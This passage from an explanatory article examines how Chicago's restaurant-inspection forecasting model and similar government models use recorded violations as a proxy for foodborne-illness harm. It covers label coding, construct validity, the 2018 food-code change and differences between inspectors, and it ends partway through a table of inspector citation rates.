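# Recorded violations as a stand-in for public-health harm in government machine learning

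## Inspection records and the models trained on them

Health departments, labour inspectorates and environmental agencies have more businesses to inspect than inspectors, so some use a statistical model to decide where to go first. The model learns from records of earlier inspections to estimate how likely the next visit to each business is to find a serious violation, and the agency starts with the most likely. Inspections are meant to prevent illness or injury, but the model learns to predict what an inspector sees on one day and chooses to write down. How well it also protects people depends on how closely recorded violations correspond to harm.

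Restaurant inspections are the best place to study how well recorded violations stand in for public-health harm, mainly because the City of Chicago published the data and code for a model it began using in 2015.

### What an inspector does and writes down

In the United States, more than 3,000 state, local and tribal agencies carry out food inspections, often under different versions of the federal Food Code (Pilet 2026, *Restaurant inspection data may help strengthen foodborne illness prevention*). What counts as a violation, and how severe it is, therefore depends on the jurisdiction.

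Inspecting some places more often than others long predates machine learning. A 1976 federal manual recommended two inspections a year, according to *Predictive models for food code violations* (2020), and people have been adjusting the frequency to some theory of risk ever since. Early researchers started from illness. Kaplan and El-Ahraf tabulated reported outbreaks by type of establishment, and ten years later Irwin and colleagues looked up the last routine inspection of restaurants that had caused 28 outbreaks.

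Routine restaurant inspections in Chicago are unannounced. According to the city's *Food Protection Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2019), the inspector, or "sanitarian," shows a badge, asks for the person in charge and explains the reason for the visit. The owner may walk along and take notes. At the end, the inspector leaves a report that lists any violations, with a deadline for correcting each one, and a summary that the restaurant must post where customers can see it.

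*Chicago revamps restaurant inspections by tapping into social media*, a February 2016 PBS NewsHour report by Megan Thompson, followed one such visit on the city's South Side. The inspector asked for the tags that show where the oysters came from, looked for clutter in the basement and found a fault in the dishwasher. Some hot food was at 118 degrees Fahrenheit instead of the required 140, so the staff had to throw it out and the inspector issued a critical citation. The restaurant failed the inspection, and the owners paid a fine. At the follow-up visit, the same inspector found everything corrected.

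Until July 2018, Chicago's food code had 14 critical violations (immediate health hazards), 15 serious ones (potential hazards) and 16 minor ones. The city then replaced these classes with "priority", "priority foundation" and "core" violations. Under the newer rules, a restaurant passes if the inspector finds no priority or priority foundation violations, passes with conditions if the staff correct all such violations on the spot, and fails otherwise. A failed inspection can close a kitchen. In October 2026, the cafeteria and patient kitchen of a Chicago hospital closed temporarily after officials found black slime and more than 200 live cockroaches, according to CBS News' *Advocate Illinois Masonic Medical Center cafeteria fails health inspection*.

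The City of Chicago's *Restaurant and Food Service Inspection Reports* describes the violations an inspector records as "merely allegations" that an owner can dispute at a hearing. The results the city posts online reflect only the findings at the time of the visit, so they do not show how a dispute was resolved. The city also says it does not intend these results to predict future findings, although its own model used them for that purpose.

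### Why the order of visits matters

Chicago has over 15,000 food establishments and, when it built the model, had about three dozen inspectors, or nearly 470 establishments for each. CityLab's *Chicago Is Predicting Food Safety Violations. Why Aren't Other Cities?* (2016) describes how the department for years worked down the complete list so that every establishment got a visit within the required time. This method gives a filthy café no priority over a clean one. If the filthy one is inspected in week eight instead of week one, its customers eat there for seven more weeks before anyone intervenes.

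When a department cannot finish its list, changing the order of inspections can change who gets inspected as well as when, because a place near the bottom may get no visit that year. In Chicago, the rules require two visits a year to high-risk establishments such as restaurants, one to medium-risk ones such as grocery stores, and one every two years to low-risk ones such as bars. In 2015, only 43.9% of high-risk establishments got both visits, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Finds Only 43.9% of Restaurants and Similar Establishments Received All Required…*. The office estimated that the department needed at least 56 more inspectors.

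The same office's *Audit of Chicago Department of Public Health Food Establishment Inspections* (2016) confirmed that the inspection data on the city's website were complete and accurate. Anyone training a model on the data can therefore expect them to match what inspectors reported, but the auditors did not set out to check whether inspectors had caught every violation.

### Terms

Six terms recur in any discussion of such models.

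| Term | Meaning | Restaurant example |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The recorded value that a model learns to predict | "At least one critical violation cited on this visit", yes or no |
| Target outcome | What the policy is meant to change | The number of people whom restaurant food makes ill |
| Proxy label | A label that takes the place of a target outcome that nobody records or that is hard to measure | The critical-violation label, in a department whose aim is less illness |
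| Risk score | The model's output, which puts establishments in order for inspection | A diner with a score of 0.31 gets its visit before a café with 0.08 |
| Construct validity | How far a measure captures the thing people take it to measure | Whether kitchens with critical citations make more customers ill than kitchens without |
| Reliability | How far repeated measurements of the same conditions agree | Whether two inspectors who see the same kitchen on the same afternoon both cite it |

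A measure can be reliable without having construct validity. Chicago's 14 critical violations, for example, included inadequate toilet facilities. Two inspectors might always agree on whether a restaurant's toilets meet the code, which would make that item highly reliable, but their agreement would not show how many diners fall ill because of the toilets. Poor reliability does limit validity, because a citation that depends heavily on which inspector visits cannot closely track the condition of the kitchen.

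Departments understandably use a proxy label, because every inspection produces a yes-or-no result, while illness is hard to trace to a particular kitchen. A Chicago chef told Thompson that a customer may blame the sushi for an illness that came from breakfast.

### How the Chicago model works

The city's data team built the model with the health department, the local non-profit Civic Consulting Alliance, and volunteer data scientists from the insurer Allstate. Two groups of outside researchers later examined the published data and code in *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019) and *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (Singh, Shah and colleagues, 2021).

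The team trained the model on 17,075 routine inspections from September 2011 to April 2014 and tested it on 1,637 from September and October 2014. It excluded inspections triggered by complaints, because people complain about some kinds of restaurant more than others. The data also include schools, hospitals and other facilities, according to an open issue from March 2019 in the City of Chicago's code repository.

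A training case is labeled positive if the inspector cited at least one of the 14 critical violations, and 14.1% of cases are. A case with five critical violations gets the same label as a case with one. Food at the wrong temperature is the most common critical violation. In the city's public records from January 2010 to June 2018, inspectors cited it on about 9% of routine visits, and no other critical violation reached 5%.

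The model has 16 inputs. Ten describe the establishment, its neighbourhood and the weather. The other six are yes-or-no indicators for groups of inspectors. The city named the groups after train lines to avoid identifying anyone.

**The formula.** The model is a logistic regression, one of the oldest tools in statistics. It takes the probability *p* of a critical citation and sets

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*₁₆*x*₁₆

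where each *x* is a feature and each *b* a coefficient that the computer fits to the training data. The quantity *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds. Adding one unit of a feature multiplies the odds by *e* to the power of its coefficient.

| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Inspector group: purple | 1.555 |
| Inspector group: blue | 0.950 |
| Inspector group: orange | 0.202 |
| Inspector group: green | −0.244 |
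| Inspector group: yellow | −0.697 |
| Inspector group: brown | −1.306 |
| Critical violation at last inspection | 0.427 or 0.302 (accounts differ) |
| Serious violation at last inspection | 0.302 or 0.427 (accounts differ) |
| Licence to serve alcohol on the premises | 0.411 |
| Licence to sell tobacco | 0.171 |
| Business licence more than four years old | −0.164 |
| Years since last inspection | 0.097 |
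| Daily high temperature (°F) | 0.005 |
| Nearby burglaries | 0.002 |
| Nearby sanitation complaints | 0.002 |
| Nearby requests for garbage carts | −0.004 |

If an establishment with a 14% chance of a critical citation also had an alcohol licence, and nothing else changed, its odds would rise by half and its chance to about 20%. The numbers at the bottom of the table are small partly because the team did not rescale those features. For example, a day 30 degrees hotter raises the odds by about 16%. The inspector groups have a much larger effect than any other feature. Moving an establishment from the brown group to the purple group, with nothing else changed, multiplies its odds by 17, which would raise a 5% chance to about 48%.

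Published accounts of the model differ on some points. Tom Schenk, who led the city's team, told Thompson that places with a tobacco licence were less likely to have violations, but the coefficient is positive in both re-analyses. Two other discrepancies affect how to read the table.

Kannan and colleagues give a past critical violation the coefficient 0.427 and a past serious one 0.302. Singh and colleagues reverse the two values. Their version is better sourced, because they reproduce the table from the city's technical report and keep the literal variable names, though either paper could contain a copying error. The discrepancy has little effect on the results. An establishment with both kinds of violation on its last report, or with neither, gets the same score under either version, and for one with only a single kind the odds differ by about 13%. Any claim that the model puts more weight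 on critical than on serious violations should first be checked by running the published code.

There is a bigger disagreement about whose habits the inspector feature captures. Kannan and colleagues take it to mean the inspector who made the previous visit, while Singh and colleagues take it to mean the one making the visit that the model is predicting. The City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting* favours the second reading, as it lists "Inspector assigned" among the predictors. Elsewhere in their paper, Kannan and colleagues also describe the inspector groups by the training inspections they performed and how often these found a critical violation. On the second reading, the score estimates how likely a particular inspector is to cite a particular place, so it can't be computed in full until someone has decided which inspector to send. Thompson, however, describes the director of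 food protection using the scores to make that decision. It is unclear how the department handled this in daily use.

### From score to schedule

In September and October 2014 the inspectors made their visits in the usual order. The data team computed a score for each of the 1,637 establishments only afterwards, so the scores cannot have influenced what the inspectors wrote.

The team then sorted the visits from highest score to lowest and reassigned them in that order to the same dates, with the same number of visits per day as before. Each visit kept its inspector and its result. If an inspector had found warm chicken on 20 October and the new schedule moved that visit to 3 September, the simulation counted a critical violation found on 3 September. Kannan and colleagues point out that this assumes the chicken would have been just as warm seven weeks earlier. They found temperature violations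 more often in the summer months, so the assumption is shaky, though less so over two months than over a year.

The inspectors had found critical violations at 258 establishments. The city's comparison runs as follows:

| | Actual order | Simulated order |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the first half | 141 (55%) | 178 (69%) |
| Found in the second half | 117 (45%) | 80 (31%) |

A random inspection order would put about half of the violating establishments in the first half, and a perfect order would put all of them there. The model moved 37 establishments from the second half to the first. Violating establishments came up 7.4 days sooner on average, with a standard deviation of 25 days.

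The standard deviation is more than three times the average, and some establishments with critical violations would have waited longer under the model than they actually did. If the changes followed a bell curve, which is only a rough guide, nearly four in ten would have. Because the number of visits per day stayed fixed, the 1,379 establishments without a critical violation would also have waited longer, by about 1.4 days on average. That delay seems a small drawback if the violations matter.

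The simulation only rearranged visits that had already happened, so the total of 258 could not change. The 25% rise that Thompson reports in the rate of finding violations is an increase in the number found in the first half, not in the total. Data-Smart City Solutions' *Delivering Faster Results with Food Inspection Forecasting* explains that the pilot's success does not mean that inspectors find more critical violations.

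Singh and colleagues repeated the exercise beyond those two months, over 16 periods of 60 days, and the city's model still found violations sooner on average than any other schedule they tried. Montgomery County, Maryland, also tested Chicago's code and found violations three days earlier.

It is more doubtful that a department could carry out the simulated schedule. The simulation held the daily total of inspections constant but not each inspector's workload. Kannan and colleagues found that all 99 establishments with the purple marker were among the first 234 visits, the first seventh of the schedule. If the marker means the current inspector, the purple group would have finished two months' work in about nine days and then had none left, while other inspectors were still waiting for theirs. Singh and colleagues raise this objection and warn that efficiency gains that ignore such limits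 may be illusory.

### No illness data

In the City of Chicago's *Mayor Emanuel Announces New Innovative System to Prioritize Food Safety Health Inspections* (2015), the mayor's office presented the system as a way to prevent foodborne illness, but the system used no records of people falling ill. The City of Chicago's *Food Inspections Evaluation* lists its data sources as business licences, food inspections, crime, garbage cart and sanitation complaints, weather and information about the inspectors. The model was trained to predict citations, and all three measures of success are based on how soon inspectors reach the places they cited. The team had a sensible reason for leaving out complaint inspections, but doing so excluded visits prompted by suspected food poisoning, which were the cases in the department's files most closely tied to illness.

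The simulation supports the claim that sorting by this score brings citations forward by about a week. Concluding that fewer people fall ill also requires assuming that the places inspectors cite are the ones that make people sick, and that reaching them a week earlier prevents some of the illness. The city's test could not have shown either assumption to be false.

### Whether Chicago still uses the model

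Kannan and colleagues date the model's first use to January 2015, and the mayor announced the model on 30 July of that year. By February 2016 the director of food protection had told Thompson that the establishments with the highest scores were inspected first. The latest published confirmation that the model was in use comes from Kannan and colleagues in October 2019. They describe the director weighing the scores against other expert knowledge and practical constraints before setting the schedule. As of December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether the model is still in use.

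The 2015 version may no longer be in use. In July 2018 the city changed its food code and abolished the category that the model predicts, and Kannan and colleagues questioned whether the model would work under the new code. They thought a year of inspections under that code might be too little data for retraining, and advised the department to match old violation codes to new ones. In June 2024 the newest open issue in the model's public software repository was still the one from March 2019. This suggests that public work on the software had stopped, but it doesn't show what the department runs internally.

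## Stating the outcome and turning violations into a label

Chicago's mayor promised less foodborne illness, while the city's data team measured how soon inspectors reached the places they cited. A department that wants a restaurant model has to decide which of these outcomes it wants to improve before it picks a label. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) advises organisations to state an algorithm's "ideal target" before they work with any data. The ideal target is what the algorithm should predict to be most useful for the decision, and the "actual target" is the variable it does predict. In a restaurant model, the ideal target is the target outcome and the actual target is the label.

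People who use a model every day may not know its label. In the playbook's running example, someone at a health-care organisation asks which variable a "risk engine" predicts, and the team lead says it predicts risk. Only the developer's promotional material states that the variable is a patient's medical costs over the next year. A restaurant owner who asks what a risk score measures could easily get the same answer.

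### Three aims for one model

A restaurant model can help a department find violations, raise compliance or prevent illness. If the aim is to find violations, success means inspectors cite more of them per visit or cite them sooner, and inspection results are enough to show this. Higher compliance means fewer kitchens break the rules on an ordinary day. To measure that, inspectors would have to visit a random sample of kitchens, including some the model ranks low. A department can measure whether fewer people fall ill from restaurant food only by tracing illnesses back to kitchens.

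If inspectors cite more restaurants this year than last, the program is finding violations, but Kannan and colleagues point out that it may also be failing at its main purpose, which is to reduce them. If every restaurant followed the rules, the program would have achieved that purpose, but inspectors using a model to find violations would find none.

Cities tend to state a health goal and then measure violations. In January 2012 the Chicago City Council replaced six-monthly inspections of every food establishment with a risk-based schedule. City leaders said this would let the health department target places more likely to cause foodborne illness, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Chicago Shifts to Risk-Based Food Inspections* (2012). Three years later the department was ranking restaurants by their chance of a critical citation.

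The same shift occurs within a single paper on Boston, *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019). It states that inspectors' main objective is to put the places with the highest risk to public health first. It also describes the task as identifying restaurants with violations, and reports that health departments considered this the most important goal. It lists deterring violations and allocating inspections fairly as further objectives. The two descriptions of the main goal agree only if the restaurants with the most violations also do the most harm.

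### The case for predicting violations

Departments still have good reasons to predict violations. The law requires restaurants to comply with food safety rules, so a department that looks for breaches is doing its job even when nobody would have fallen ill. A violation also gives the inspector grounds to act. An inspector can order staff to throw out chicken held at an unsafe temperature, but cannot fine an owner just because the restaurant seems likely to make people ill. In Boston, a critical violation leads to another inspection within 30 days. In New York State, a restaurant must stop serving food at once if staff cannot correct certain hazards during the visit.

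The other advantage is the amount of data. Cai and Tsai (2026), in *Temporal Screening of High-Risk Food Service Inspections in New York State, 2023–2025*, trained and tested a model on 55,454 inspections of 20,082 establishments. They cite federal surveillance that counted only 800 outbreaks, at 875 retail food establishments, in 2017–2019. A single city would probably have too few outbreaks to train a model on.

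These reasons are enough to justify using violations as the label if the aim is to find violations. To help prevent illness, the label also has to rank restaurants roughly by the harm they cause. Whether it does depends on what happens between a fault in the kitchen and a customer falling ill.

### From a kitchen fault to an illness

Suppose a cook leaves a large pot of rice to cool overnight. *Bacillus cereus*, a bacterium common in starchy food, multiplies in it, and customers eat the rice the next day.

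| Link | In the example | What a violation record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The rice cools too slowly | Anything that happens when no inspector is there, such as overnight cooling |
| Contamination | Bacteria multiply in the rice | Whether the food contains anything harmful, and how much |
| Exposure | Customers eat the rice | How many portions the restaurant sells |
| Illness | Some of them fall ill | How vulnerable the customers are and how severe the illness is |
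| Illness averted | After a visit, the cook uses shallow trays | Whether the change lasts, and whether the cook would have made it anyway |

The link between condition and illness is hard to quantify. *Predictive models for food code violations* explains that investigators know what percentage of outbreaks come from improper cooling, but not what percentage of improperly cooled foods make anyone ill, so nobody can say how likely a pot of bean soup is to cause illness after eight hours of cooling. To find out, researchers would have to compare the meals of people who fell ill with those of people who did not. The health department in Columbus, Ohio, applied for federal grants in the 1990s to do this with food diaries from a weight-loss website, but the reviewers rejected each proposal.

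Exposure is easier to estimate, and some older inspection schemes took it into account. The food-safety researcher Bryan suggested basing inspection frequency on the foods a restaurant serves, the risky steps in preparing them and the average number of customers a day. None of the 16 inputs to Chicago's model counts customers. Adding customer numbers would not make the model account for exposure, because it would use them only to predict the chance of a citation. A busy restaurant would move up the list if busy restaurants got more citations, but not because a fault there reaches more people.

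Even a count of illnesses doesn't measure their severity. Cai and Tsai cite federal estimates that norovirus causes the most foodborne illnesses in the United States, while *Salmonella* causes the most hospitalisations and deaths. A department trying to prevent deaths would therefore rank kitchens differently from one trying to prevent as many illnesses as possible.

### What a visit is worth

A simple formula brings these links together:

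expected illnesses averted = *h* × *m* × *r* × *s*

Here *h* is the chance that the kitchen has a hazard, *m* is the number of meals it will serve before the next visit, *r* is the chance that a meal served under that hazard makes someone ill, and *s* is the share of the hazard that the visit removes. The formula assumes that the hazard would otherwise last until the next visit. For a kitchen with several hazards, the department would calculate the product for each one and add the results.

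The invented example below compares two restaurants. It generously assumes that the chance of a citation equals the chance of a hazard.

| | Small restaurant | Large restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a hazard (*h*) | 40% | 15% |
| Meals before the next visit (*m*) | 60 a day for 180 days = 10,800 | 500 a day for 180 days = 90,000 |
| Illness risk per meal (*r*) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Share of the hazard removed (*s*) | 50% | 50% |
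| **Expected illnesses averted** | **0.22** | **0.68** |

A model trained on citations ranks the small restaurant first for inspection, although a visit to the large one would avert about three times as many illnesses. With the other values equal, visiting the large restaurant averts more illnesses if it serves more than about 2.7 times as many meals, because the small restaurant's 40% is about 2.7 times the large one's 15%.

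If the illness risk per meal, *r*, is the same in both restaurants, it cancels out, and the department can rank them by *h* × *m* × *s* without knowing *r*. The department does need *r* to judge whether the exercise is worthwhile, or to compare hazards that differ in how often they make people ill.

When a model changes only the order of visits, as Chicago's does, *m* should count only the meals served in the days gained. Moving a visit forward by a week would then avert 0.026 illnesses at the large restaurant, or one for every 38 such moves, and 0.008 at the small one. The ranking doesn't change, but the benefit is much smaller than before.

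### Risk and the effect of a visit

The first three terms of the formula give the number of illnesses to expect if nobody visits, and the fourth, *s*, gives the share that a visit would prevent. Ranking restaurants by risk gives the same order as ranking them by benefit only if *s* is about equal for every restaurant. Suppose the large restaurant's problem is an undersized cold room that the owner will not replace, and a visit removes only a tenth of the hazard. The visit would then avert 0.14 illnesses, and the small restaurant would rank first again.

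Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue that public agencies often overlook this difference. They cite two attempts to help struggling students. An observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts suggested that it had little or no effect on student success. At Georgia State University, a six-year randomised trial found that advising based on student data raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. The two cases differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but they suggest that the value of a prediction depends on the help that follows it.

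Liu and colleagues recommend drawing a "program logic model", a diagram that runs from an organisation's resources through its activities to its final goals. For restaurant inspections, it would run from inspectors' hours to visits, corrected faults and finally fewer illnesses. Drawing the diagram also helps an agency see options other than a better ranking. Liu and colleagues note that an agency may do more for its goal by adding resources than by rationing them better. In Chicago, that could have meant hiring some of the 56 additional inspectors that the city's inspector general found it lacked.

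Inspections also shape the data that a model learns from. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents a causal diagram in which a decision can affect both the target outcome and its proxy. In its medical example, enrolling a patient in a treatment program improves the patient's health but raises the cost of care, so a model trained on costs would treat the improvement as a decline. Similarly, an inspection that produces a citation may also remove the hazard, so a kitchen can have a violation on record for a problem that the inspection fixed. A kitchen that nobody inspected in a given period has no record for that period, which is the problem of selective labels.

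### Predicting one thing while hoping for another

In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (2021), economist Sendhil Mullainathan and physician Ziad Obermeyer name the general problem in their title and argue that an algorithm trained on a badly measured proxy can reproduce racial bias and spread it on a large scale. They had already warned in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (2017) that health data measure neither inputs nor outcomes perfectly, so a model can magnify errors already in the system.

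Their main case is a family of algorithms that choose patients for extra care. The hospitals wanted to find the people with the greatest health needs, but no dataset records need directly, so the developers used future medical costs instead. Sick people generate costs, but Black patients often got less care than equally ill white patients and therefore cost less. The algorithms predicted costs accurately for both groups, so Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score.

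This kind of error is hard to detect because the usual tests compare a model's predictions with its label. The playbook contrasts it with the error in pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen from light that passes through the skin. They work less well on Black patients, probably because their developers relied mainly on data from white patients. More varied data can improve an oximeter because it already estimates the right quantity, but more data would not help an algorithm that predicts costs when the hospital cares about need. Similarly, a restaurant model trained on a million inspections instead of 17,075 would probably predict citations better, but it still would not account for how many people eat at each place.

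The comparison with health care is limited because restaurants must follow the food code, while no law requires patients to have low costs. If a department wants to raise compliance, violations measure its goal much more directly than costs measure a patient's need for care. The comparison fits better when a department says that its model prevents illness.

Social scientists have long had methods for checking such proxies. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) distinguish a "construct", something people want to know about but cannot observe directly, from its "operationalization", the quantity they calculate in its place. They describe even a measurement of height as the true value plus an error. The errors cancel out over many measurements if they are random, but not if they tend in one direction. On dating websites, for example, men overstate their height more often than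 women, and by more.

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. Five of them lead to questions a department could ask about a critical-violation label.

| Aspect | Question about the label |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the cited kitchens look more dangerous to people who know kitchens? |
| Content validity | Does the label cover everything that makes a restaurant harmful, including its number of customers? |
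| Convergent validity | Do the cited kitchens also do worse on a trusted measure, such as laboratory tests of food and surfaces? |
| Discriminant validity | Does the label vary with things that have nothing to do with hazards, such as which inspector came? |
| Predictive validity | Do the cited kitchens go on to make more people ill? |

Predictive validity is easy to confuse with accuracy on new data. Chicago tested only whether the model could predict later citations. A test of predictive validity would have compared citations with something outside the inspection system. Jacobs and Wallach also warn against checking one weak measure against another of the same kind. Two scores that use arrests as a proxy for crime will probably agree, and so will two restaurant measures taken from the same inspector's report.

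Sources disagree somewhat about how much these checks achieve. According to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, the cost algorithm would have passed a conventional validity test, because cost is a reliable measure of how much care people use. Jacobs and Wallach, however, find that cost fails on content, discriminant and predictive validity. The conclusions differ because cost is a good measure of use but a poor measure of need, so the result depends on which construct is tested. The outcome therefore has to be stated precisely before a validity test can be useful, and "risk" is too vague.

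### Three ways to code the same visit

A department that decides to predict violations must still turn a report with several findings into one value. Chicago's label is yes if the inspector found any critical violation and no otherwise. Boston instead adds up points, according to Glaeser and colleagues. A non-critical violation such as a building defect counts 1, a critical violation such as fruit flies counts 2, and a "food-borne illness risk factor" such as insufficient refrigeration counts 5. Between 2007 and 2015, Boston restaurants scored from 0 to 60 on a single visit.

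Cai and Tsai chose a stricter yes-or-no rule for New York State. Their label is positive if the inspector records at least two critical violations, or at least one that remains uncorrected.

The following table shows the result of applying each rule to three invented inspections. For simplicity, any violation that is critical in Chicago is treated as critical in New York too, an assumption that would need checking in a real comparison.

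| Inspection | Chicago | Boston | New York study |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a refrigerator is too warm, and the staff correct it during the visit | Positive | 5 | Negative |
| B: six building defects, such as cracked tiles | Negative | 6 | Negative |
| C: fruit flies in the kitchen, still there when the inspector leaves | Positive | 2 | Positive |

Under Chicago's rule, A and C are equally bad and B is fine. Boston's points give B the highest score and C the lowest, while the New York rule picks out only C. All three rules are defensible, but each contains a judgement about harm. Boston's weights make six cracked tiles worse than a warm refrigerator, and give a menu without allergen advice the same 5 points as poor refrigeration. Under the New York rule, staff get credit for correcting a fault on the spot, which makes sense if the correction lasts, but the customers who ate there that morning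 were still exposed.

The share of positives also depends on the period a label covers. *Predictive models for food code violations* describes a 1992 student project in Columbus that counted a restaurant as a failure if it had failed a standard inspection at least once in five years. By that measure, 528 of 1,000 full-menu restaurants were positive, compared with 14.1% of single visits in Chicago's training data and 7.97% in the New York study. These figures are a poor guide to which city has the cleaner kitchens, because they depend so heavily on the labeling rule.

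Cai and Tsai trained their neural network on inspections from before July 2024, tuned it on those from the next six months, and tested it on 8,484 inspections from 2025. The model used only information available before each visit, including violations and inspectors' written comments from earlier visits. The area under the curve was 0.846, which means a randomly chosen positive inspection scored higher than a randomly chosen negative one about 85% of the time.

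That figure makes the model look better than it would seem in daily use, because positive cases are rare. The test data contained about 705 of them. At the threshold Cai and Tsai chose, the model flagged roughly 750 inspections, of which about 314 were positive, so it missed more than half of the positive cases. The model is still useful for deciding where to go first, since a flagged inspection was five times as likely to be positive as an average one.

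Most of the model's advantage came from past inspection results. When Cai and Tsai removed the numerical history, average precision (a measure of how well the model places positive cases near the top of its list) fell from 0.424 to 0.318. The model is good at recognising places that inspectors have repeatedly written up. Cai and Tsai acknowledge that their label is not the same as confirmed illness or an outbreak, and the 0.846 figure does not depend on whether the flagged restaurants ever made anyone ill.

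### What Chicago's label mostly contains

When a label combines 14 violations, the ones that inspectors cite most often dominate it. Kannan and colleagues counted the citations on routine visits from January 2010 to June 2018.

| Critical violation | Citations | Share of visits |
|---|---|---|
| Food temperature | 4,418 | 9.3% |
| Food storage facilities | 2,233 | 4.7% |
| Sanitising solution in the rinse cycle | 1,239 | 2.6% |
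| Hand-washing facilities | 1,012 | 2.1% |
| Toilet facilities | 895 | 1.9% |
| Staff hand-washing and hygiene | 826 | 1.7% |
| Connection to the water supply | 307 | 0.6% |
| Sewage and waste water | 233 | 0.5% |
| Cross-contamination | 227 | 0.5% |
| Food source, spoilage and labels | 219 | 0.5% |
| Rodents, insects or other animals | 90 | 0.2% |
| Temperature of the wash and rinse cycle | 52 | 0.1% |
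| Earlier serious violation not corrected | 37 | 0.1% |
| Staff with infections not restricted | 8 | Under 0.1% |

Kannan and colleagues describe both of the top two rows as temperature-related, and together they make up 56% of the 11,796 citations. Chicago's model therefore largely predicts whether an inspector will find a temperature problem. This may be one reason weather is a useful input.

Temperature control matters because bacteria multiply in warm food, but norovirus does not multiply in food and often reaches customers through the hands of an infected worker. In the federal surveillance that Cai and Tsai cite, norovirus accounted for 47.0% of the outbreaks with a known or suspected cause, and *Salmonella* for 18.6%. Yet Chicago's inspectors cited a restaurant for failing to restrict infected staff only eight times in eight and a half years. The two hand-washing items, which also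 relate to norovirus, make up about 16% of the citations.

Infected staff are surely more common than eight citations suggest. An inspector can take the temperature of a piece of chicken but cannot tell that a cook was vomiting the night before. The label therefore gives most weight to hazards that are common and easy to detect during a short visit.

A department could train separate models for temperature, hygiene and pests, and then decide how much weight to give each. The Columbus project could already predict temperature violations separately from other failures. Separate models would work for common violations, but a model can't learn much about a violation with only eight recorded cases.

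### How the 2018 food code changed the label

Chicago's inspectors began enforcing parts of the 2017 federal Food Code on 1 July 2018, according to the Chicago Department of Public Health's *Food Code Rules Update*. The department's *Chicago Food Code Major Changes* matches each old class of violation to a new one, so the change can look like a simple renaming. A programmer could replace the old names in an afternoon, and the model would run.

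The new classes do not contain the same violations as the old ones, however. In the federal code, a priority item directly eliminates or reduces a hazard, a priority foundation item supports a priority item, and a core item concerns general sanitation. Chicago's old list of critical violations included rodents and insects. The City of Chicago's *Understand Health Code Requirements for Food Establishments* now lists inadequate pest control as an example of a priority foundation violation, one class lower, though the two items may not cover the same conditions.

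The top class of violations may well be more closely tied to illness under the new code. Doug Toole, who ran a county health department elsewhere in Illinois, told the local news site CU-CitizenAccess that the state's new code ranked violations by their "historical attribution to food-borne illnesses". Kannan and colleagues also expect more consistent data, because inspectors now mark explicitly whether a restaurant complies with each item. These are reasons to prefer the new records for training, but they do not make the old and new labels comparable.

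Some violations have no counterpart in the old code. Lawyer Darin Williams explains in *New Chicago Food Code Requires Employee Health Policy* (2018) that restaurants now need a written policy on how staff report illness, and proof that employees have acknowledged their duty to report. A missing policy is a priority foundation violation. Inspectors almost never recorded anything about sick staff before. Now they can, but they record only whether a document exists, so a restaurant can avoid this violation even if a cook is working with a fever.

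Further changes to the classes took effect in February 2019, and the department later proposed assigning severity classes to items that lacked them. The safest approach is to store each violation under its own item number, with the version of the code in force that day, and to build the label from the items. A model builder can then match the old temperature violations to the new ones and leave out violations that have no equivalent. If the label instead counts every violation in the top two classes, a restaurant without a written health policy is treated as riskier from 1 July 2018, even if nothing in its kitchen has changed.

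## Measuring how much of the label comes from the inspector

However carefully a department codes its label, the value still depends on who made the visit. A restaurant gets a critical citation only if a violation is present and the inspector both notices it and writes it down:

P(citation) = P(violation present) × P(inspector records it, if present)

Suppose 14% of inspections end in a citation. Inspectors might be recording 70% of violations in a city where 20% of kitchens have one, or 35% in a city where 40% do. The records would look the same in both cases because they show only the product of the violation rate and the detection rate. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2014), a study of Florida restaurants, starts from this problem.

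A department can still find out whether the second factor varies between inspectors. If it does, the label contains differential label error, which is error at a rate that differs between inspectors, places or groups.

### Splitting the variation

The variation in inspection results has three parts:

total variation = restaurants + inspectors + everything else

"Everything else" includes chance events, such as a refrigerator breaking down that morning. The effects of restaurants and inspectors are hard to separate because most inspectors work in their own district. If an inspector with a high citation rate covers a neighbourhood of old kitchens, the kitchens may explain the high rate. Departments and researchers have used three kinds of comparison to separate them.

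| Comparison | What else could explain a gap | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Each inspector's average result | The inspectors visit different restaurants | Tennessee |
| Different inspectors at the same restaurant on different dates | The kitchen changed between visits | Chicago, Florida |
| Two inspectors in the same kitchen at the same time | Inspectors may behave differently beside a colleague | King County, Washington |

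One easy way to look for differences between inspectors is to compare their average scores. Jones, Pavlin and colleagues (2004) did this in *Restaurant Inspection Scores and Foodborne Disease*, using 167,574 routine inspections in Tennessee between 1993 and 2000. All the inspectors had the same initial training and used the same 44-item, 100-point form. Among the 190 inspectors with at least 100 visits each, average scores ranged from 69 to 92, with a median of 82. County averages ranged only from 75 to 88. Jones and colleagues think regional differences in restaurant quality are unlikely to explain much of the variation, but they did not compare inspectors at the same restaurants.

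### Chicago's six groups

Chicago's data allow a better test. The city's team sorted inspectors into six groups by how readily they cited critical violations. Kannan and colleagues report the number of visits in the training data, and Singh and colleagues report the citation rates.

| Inspector group | Training visits | Citation rate, all visits | Citation rate, restaurants that another group also visited |
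|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | 1,174 | 40.8% | 40.2% |
| Blue | 2,897 | 25.5% | 25.2% |
| Orange | 3,769 | 13.8% | 15.1% |
| Green | 4,595 | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| Yellow | 2,762 | 5.9% | 6.7% |
| Brown | 1,878 | 2.5% | 2.5% |

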